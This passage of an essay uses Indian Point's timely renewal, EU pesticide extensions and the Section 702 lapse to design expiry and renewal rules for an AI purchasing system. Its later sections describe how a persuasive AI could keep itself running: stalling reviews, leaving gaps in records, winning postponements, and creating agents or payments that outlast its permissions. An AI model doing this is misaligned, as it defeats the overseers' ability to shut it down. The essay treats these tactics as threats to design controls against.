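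### Keeping a tolerable fallback

The purchasing company could prepare a fallback by keeping an older ordering program working, or by having staff place one order in ten by hand so that they remember how. Suppose this costs $8,000 a month and reduces the loss from stopping a safe system from $200,000 to $50,000. Without the fallback, a committee that is 60% confident in the system renews it, at an expected loss of $80,000 (40% of $200,000). With the fallback, the committee lets the system lapse, at an expected loss of $30,000. Adding the $8,000 brings the total to $38,000, so the fallback is worth paying for even though the company hopes never to use it.

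A reduced mode, in which the same system keeps running with fewer permissions, is cheaper to maintain. It suits a committee that thinks the company uses the system too widely. It doesn't suit one that thinks the system may be unsafe, since a system that can still read contracts and message staff can still do harm and argue for its return. For that committee, the fallback should be something other than the system under review. (Whether the system should keep running while a decision is pending is a separate question.)

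The committee also needs an accurate idea of how well the fallback works, which Oregon's voters lacked. The company could find out by switching the system off for a day each quarter and recording which orders fail. A one-day test will understate the harm of a month-long lapse, because staff can postpone difficult orders until the system returns. Unannounced tests would be more realistic, and a week-long test every year would reveal problems that take longer to appear.

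However, a tolerable fallback makes the deadline less alarming, so fewer people will make sure that the committee votes. In May 1989, two years after Oregon adopted its safety net, 48 districts were relying on it. *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) describes one in Josephine County that had laid off 65 employees in two years, had no music, art or physical education teachers, and had stopped all its school buses for a time. State officials put it and seven other districts in a new category, "All Options Exhausted". The schools got worse, but because they stayed open, there was no crisis like the one a closure would have caused.

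That month, voters rejected a plan to give such districts a permanent tax base, 59% to 41%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. The safety net may have made the problem seem less urgent, but the plan would have raised taxes in some areas, and some voters saw it as a step towards a sales tax.

A more recent Oregon vote shows the benefit of preparing for refusal. In May 2026, voters in the Newberg-Dundee school district rejected a levy worth about $6.1 million a year, by 57.6% to 42.4% in unofficial results. Newsberg (2026), a local news site, reports that the district had already drafted its budget on the assumption that the levy would fail. The cuts were still painful, but voters could reject the levy without forcing the district to improvise a budget.

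Less alarm partly helps the purchasing committee. It removes the pressure to accept bad terms on the last day, and a missed vote does less harm because the fallback works. But a useful system might stay off for months because nobody misses it enough to put it back on the agenda. The company could prevent this by requiring a decision within 30 days of any lapse, with a report on what the fallback fails to do.

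Fallbacks also degrade over time. Oregon's safety net guaranteed a sum in dollars, so inflation reduced what it could buy. An old ordering program gradually stops working as suppliers change their systems, and if nobody has used it for a year, the committee may not discover the failure until after refusing renewal.

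## Can the system keep running while renewal is undecided?

A permission can run out before the overseers have finished reviewing it. Suppose the purchasing system's permission ends on 30 June, and the committee received the renewal request in May but is still waiting for an audit. If the system may keep running until the committee decides, it stays on for as long as the committee does nothing. The system then continues by default, even though the company's rule still contains an expiry date.

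### Timely renewal

Under US law, many federal licences stay in force while a renewal request is pending. Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, which appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, applies this rule to licences for continuing activities, provided that the licensee made a "timely and sufficient application". Lawyers call this timely renewal. It protects a business that has filed properly from having to close because the agency is slow.

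The same subsection makes it harder to stop the activity in the meantime. Before an agency suspends or revokes a licence, it must usually give written notice of its reasons and a chance to comply. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sets its own filing deadlines. Under the NRC's *§ 2.109 Effect of timely renewal application*, the general deadline is 30 days before the licence expires, but for a nuclear power plant it is five years. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991) explains that 30 days would be too short for a technical review of about two years and a hearing that could add another year or more. The NRC first proposed three years, then chose five to match an existing deadline for decommissioning plans.

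An application is sufficient if it contains the required reports and analyses. NRC staff decide whether it does, and opponents can't challenge that decision in a hearing. If the application later needs additions, the plant keeps running while the licensee supplies them. One commenter warned that licensees could abuse this arrangement, and the NRC replied that its detailed requirements for applications should prevent that.

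### Eleven years at Indian Point

Indian Point had two working reactors 24 miles north of New York City. Its operator, Entergy, applied on 30 April 2007 to run them for another 20 years. According to the NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 2 and 3*, staff found the application sufficient on 25 July 2007. From then on, Entergy could keep the reactors running after their licences expired, unless the NRC refused to renew them.

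Unit 2's licence reached its expiry date on 28 September 2013, and Unit 3's on 12 December 2015. Both reactors kept running under their old licences until the NRC ruled on the renewal application on 17 September 2018, more than eleven years after Entergy filed it.

Such reviews typically take 18 to 24 months, or about 30 months with a hearing, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Indian Point 3 operation*. This one took longer partly because opponents raised so many contentions, the formal objections that a hearing must resolve. Timely renewal let Unit 2 keep running past 2013 while the hearing continued, so the opponents' objections helped to postpone the refusal they wanted.

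In January 2017, Entergy, New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper announced a settlement under which the plant would close early. Entergy asked for a shorter renewal, and the licensing board dismissed the remaining contentions that March. The NRC (2018) then renewed Unit 2's licence to April 2024 and Unit 3's to April 2025. Entergy's *NRC Issues Renewed Operating Licenses for Indian Point* gives earlier closing dates under the settlement, April 2020 and April 2021, and cites low wholesale power prices as the main reason for closing. On that schedule, Unit 2 would run for about six years and seven months past its licence's original expiry date, three-quarters of that time before the NRC had decided whether to allow it.

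The reactors remained under supervision in the meantime. Entergy had to meet all its existing licence conditions, and it began the programmes it had promised for managing ageing equipment during the renewal period. The NRC inspected Unit 3's preparations before the expiry date. Anyone could also petition the NRC to suspend or revoke a licence, as its *Filing a Renewed License Application* notes. But under all of these safeguards, a reactor would stop only if somebody acted.

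### Extensions granted one at a time

In the European Union, a pesticide ingredient's approval expires on schedule even if a renewal application is pending, unless the European Commission extends it. The Commission may do so only if the approval is likely to expire before a renewal decision for reasons beyond the applicant's control. In principle, then, a complete application is not enough to keep the approval in force.

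The fungicide boscalid shows how little this can matter in practice. Its approval was due to end in July 2018, and the renewal application arrived three years earlier. In *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union recounts six extensions, the last to April 2026. Together they added more than seven and a half years to a ten-year approval. The fifth extension covered about 50 substances in one regulation, and several of the regulations gave nearly the same explanation for the delay.

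In November 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission in cases about boscalid and two other substances. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025) summarises the rulings: extensions must be exceptional and last only as long as the review needs. The Commission must also check whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for example by supplying poor data. For boscalid, the EU's food safety authority asked for information on 122 points in August 2019, and the applicant replied by mid-September. The Commission now has to examine this kind of history, though these facts don't establish who caused the delay.

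Dimoxystrobin, one of the other substances, stayed on the market through six extensions before the Commission refused to renew its approval in 2023. PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), a letter from a group that campaigns against pesticides, argues that incomplete files help companies by letting them sell for longer. A Commission lawyer had argued in court that companies have no interest in slowing the process. Both can be right, since a company that expects refusal benefits from delay, while one that expects approval wants a quick decision.

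### Two deadlines that passed

The US Congress used short extensions in 2026 while it argued over Section 702, the foreign surveillance law that lapsed in June. A bill signed on 18 April extended the law to 30 April, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that Congress added six weeks on 30 April, with a House vote of 261 to 111. The President signed the second extension the same day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026). To keep the law in force, its supporters needed a majority for a short extension, but did not have to agree on its long-term terms.

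Section 702 ended automatically on 12 June after a further extension failed, but surveillance under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and authorisations remain valid until their own expiry dates. On 17 March 2026, a special court had approved a year of surveillance, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. In 2008, during a gap between an earlier law and Section 702, Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued before the gap, and the court made it comply.

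The agencies lost little in June because they had obtained the court's approval in March. On 20 November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the law was still expired but that collection could continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress acts.

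A lapse in funding from Congress had a more immediate effect on the NRC, which announced in an undated notice on its website that it had "ceased normal operations." Only work needed for critical health and safety functions and some designated projects continued, including projects specified in an executive order.

### How often does renewal fail?

These cases don't show how often an expiry date ends in refusal. PAN Europe counts 54 pesticide ingredients that the EU refused or withdrew through the renewal process from 2011 onwards. The EU had not previously listed 31 of them as candidates for replacement by safer products, so the reviews seem to have found problems that earlier screening missed. But to calculate a renewal rate, we would also need the number of ingredients that passed.

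The NRC counted 61 reactors with renewed licences by August 2010 but gave no matching count of refusals. Even a complete approval rate could mislead, because owners who expect to fail may close a plant or withdraw a product without applying. Reactors also rarely need timely renewal (43 of those 61 had applied more than ten years before their licences expired), so Indian Point is an example of what the rule permits rather than a typical case.

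### The case for extensions

Without extensions, a reviewer can stop a safe system by being slow. Suppose the company has 60 AI systems on monthly renewal and one evaluator, who needs two days for each. The evaluator can finish about ten reviews in a month, and the other 50 systems would lapse however safe they were. A hostile committee member could also make a system lapse by repeatedly asking for more evidence, without having to win a vote.

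Events outside a renewal review can also delay the decision. Power Magazine's *NRC: Entergy Can Continue Operating Indian Point 2 after License Expiration* reports that a court rejected parts of the NRC's general rule on storing spent fuel in June 2012. The NRC then put off every final licensing decision that depended on the rule, including those for Indian Point. Entergy said the plant supplied about a quarter of the power used in New York City and neighbouring Westchester County. Closing a reactor there in 2013 because of a nationwide legal problem would have provided no evidence about whether that reactor was safe.

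An organisation may also abandon expiry dates if its reviewers can't meet the deadlines. The European Commission has proposed indefinite approvals for most pesticide ingredients, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. One justification is the food safety authority's backlog. In an open letter described in Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), scientists question this justification, citing the authority's statement that a modest increase in its resources could significantly speed up the work. EU member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in September 2026 but had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026).

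A company can make delay less useful to either side by hiring enough reviewers and allowing a short extension only when the system and its supporters did not cause the delay.

### Terms for an AI system

If the purchasing company copied timely renewal, the department using the system would only have to file a complete request on time. Suppose it does so for 99% of reviews, and the committee decides at 80% of them and favours the system in 90% of its decisions, as before. The system then has a 36% chance of lasting the year, compared with 37% under continuation by default and 2% under a strict renewal rule.

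Letting a persuasive AI run while its renewal request is pending would also change its tactics. If it expected a refusal, it would benefit from delay. It could leave gaps in its records, answer questions slowly or propose one more test.

Requiring a complete application would do little to restrain the system. The NRC set no minimum renewal term partly because it expected the cost of each application to discourage repeated short renewals, but an AI system can draft a long application in minutes. The company could require something the system can't produce itself, such as an outside evaluator's signed report, before a request counts as complete.

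An early filing deadline gives reviewers time, but the evidence will be older when the permission starts. If the request for July must arrive by 1 June, it can't include evidence from June. For a system that changes quickly, the company might prefer quarterly renewals with a month for review.

The company also has to define what counts as a decision. If the system stays on when the committee defers renewal or approves it "in principle", the persuader only has to get the committee to postpone. A doubtful member may support a postponement more readily than a renewal. A stricter rule would count only a vote that names the system, its permissions and their end date. Appeals need similar care, because if a refusal has no effect until an appeal ends, the persuader needs only one employee willing to appeal.

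Limiting temporary extensions preserves part of the renewal rule's effect. In the table, each extension lets the system run for a month after a missed vote, but a vote against renewal still stops it.

| Missed reviews that extensions may cover in a year | Chance of lasting the year |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 8% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 27% |
| No limit | 37% |

Who grants the extension also matters. If any one of the five members could sign it, a persuader with a 60% chance of winning over each member would have a 99% chance of getting a signature. If only a security officer outside the department could sign, the persuader would have to convince that officer. The officer could apply the General Court's conditions by giving reasons specific to the system, checking who caused the delay and allowing only the time the remaining work needs. A single extension for every system on the agenda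 would not meet those conditions.

A missed renewal also has to shut the system down in practice. Suppose an administrator must switch the system off after a missed renewal, but does so only half the time. The system's chance of lasting the year rises from 2% to 9%, and the persuader again benefits from inaction, this time the administrator's. If the system's credentials stopped working on the expiry date, the administrator wouldn't need to act, provided that the system can't issue itself new ones.

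The purchasing system may have granted permissions that outlast its own, much as the March court order outlasted Section 702. It might have scheduled payments for August, or started other AI agents with year-long access to supplier accounts. Unless these payments and access rights expire when the system's own permissions do, a persuasive system that expects to lose the renewal decision in June could set them up in May.

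Some work may be unsafe to interrupt, such as a half-complete payment, so the company may need a list of tasks that can finish after a lapse. The persuader would then benefit from getting as many tasks as possible on the list. Someone outside the department should write the list well before the deadline and set a time limit for each task.
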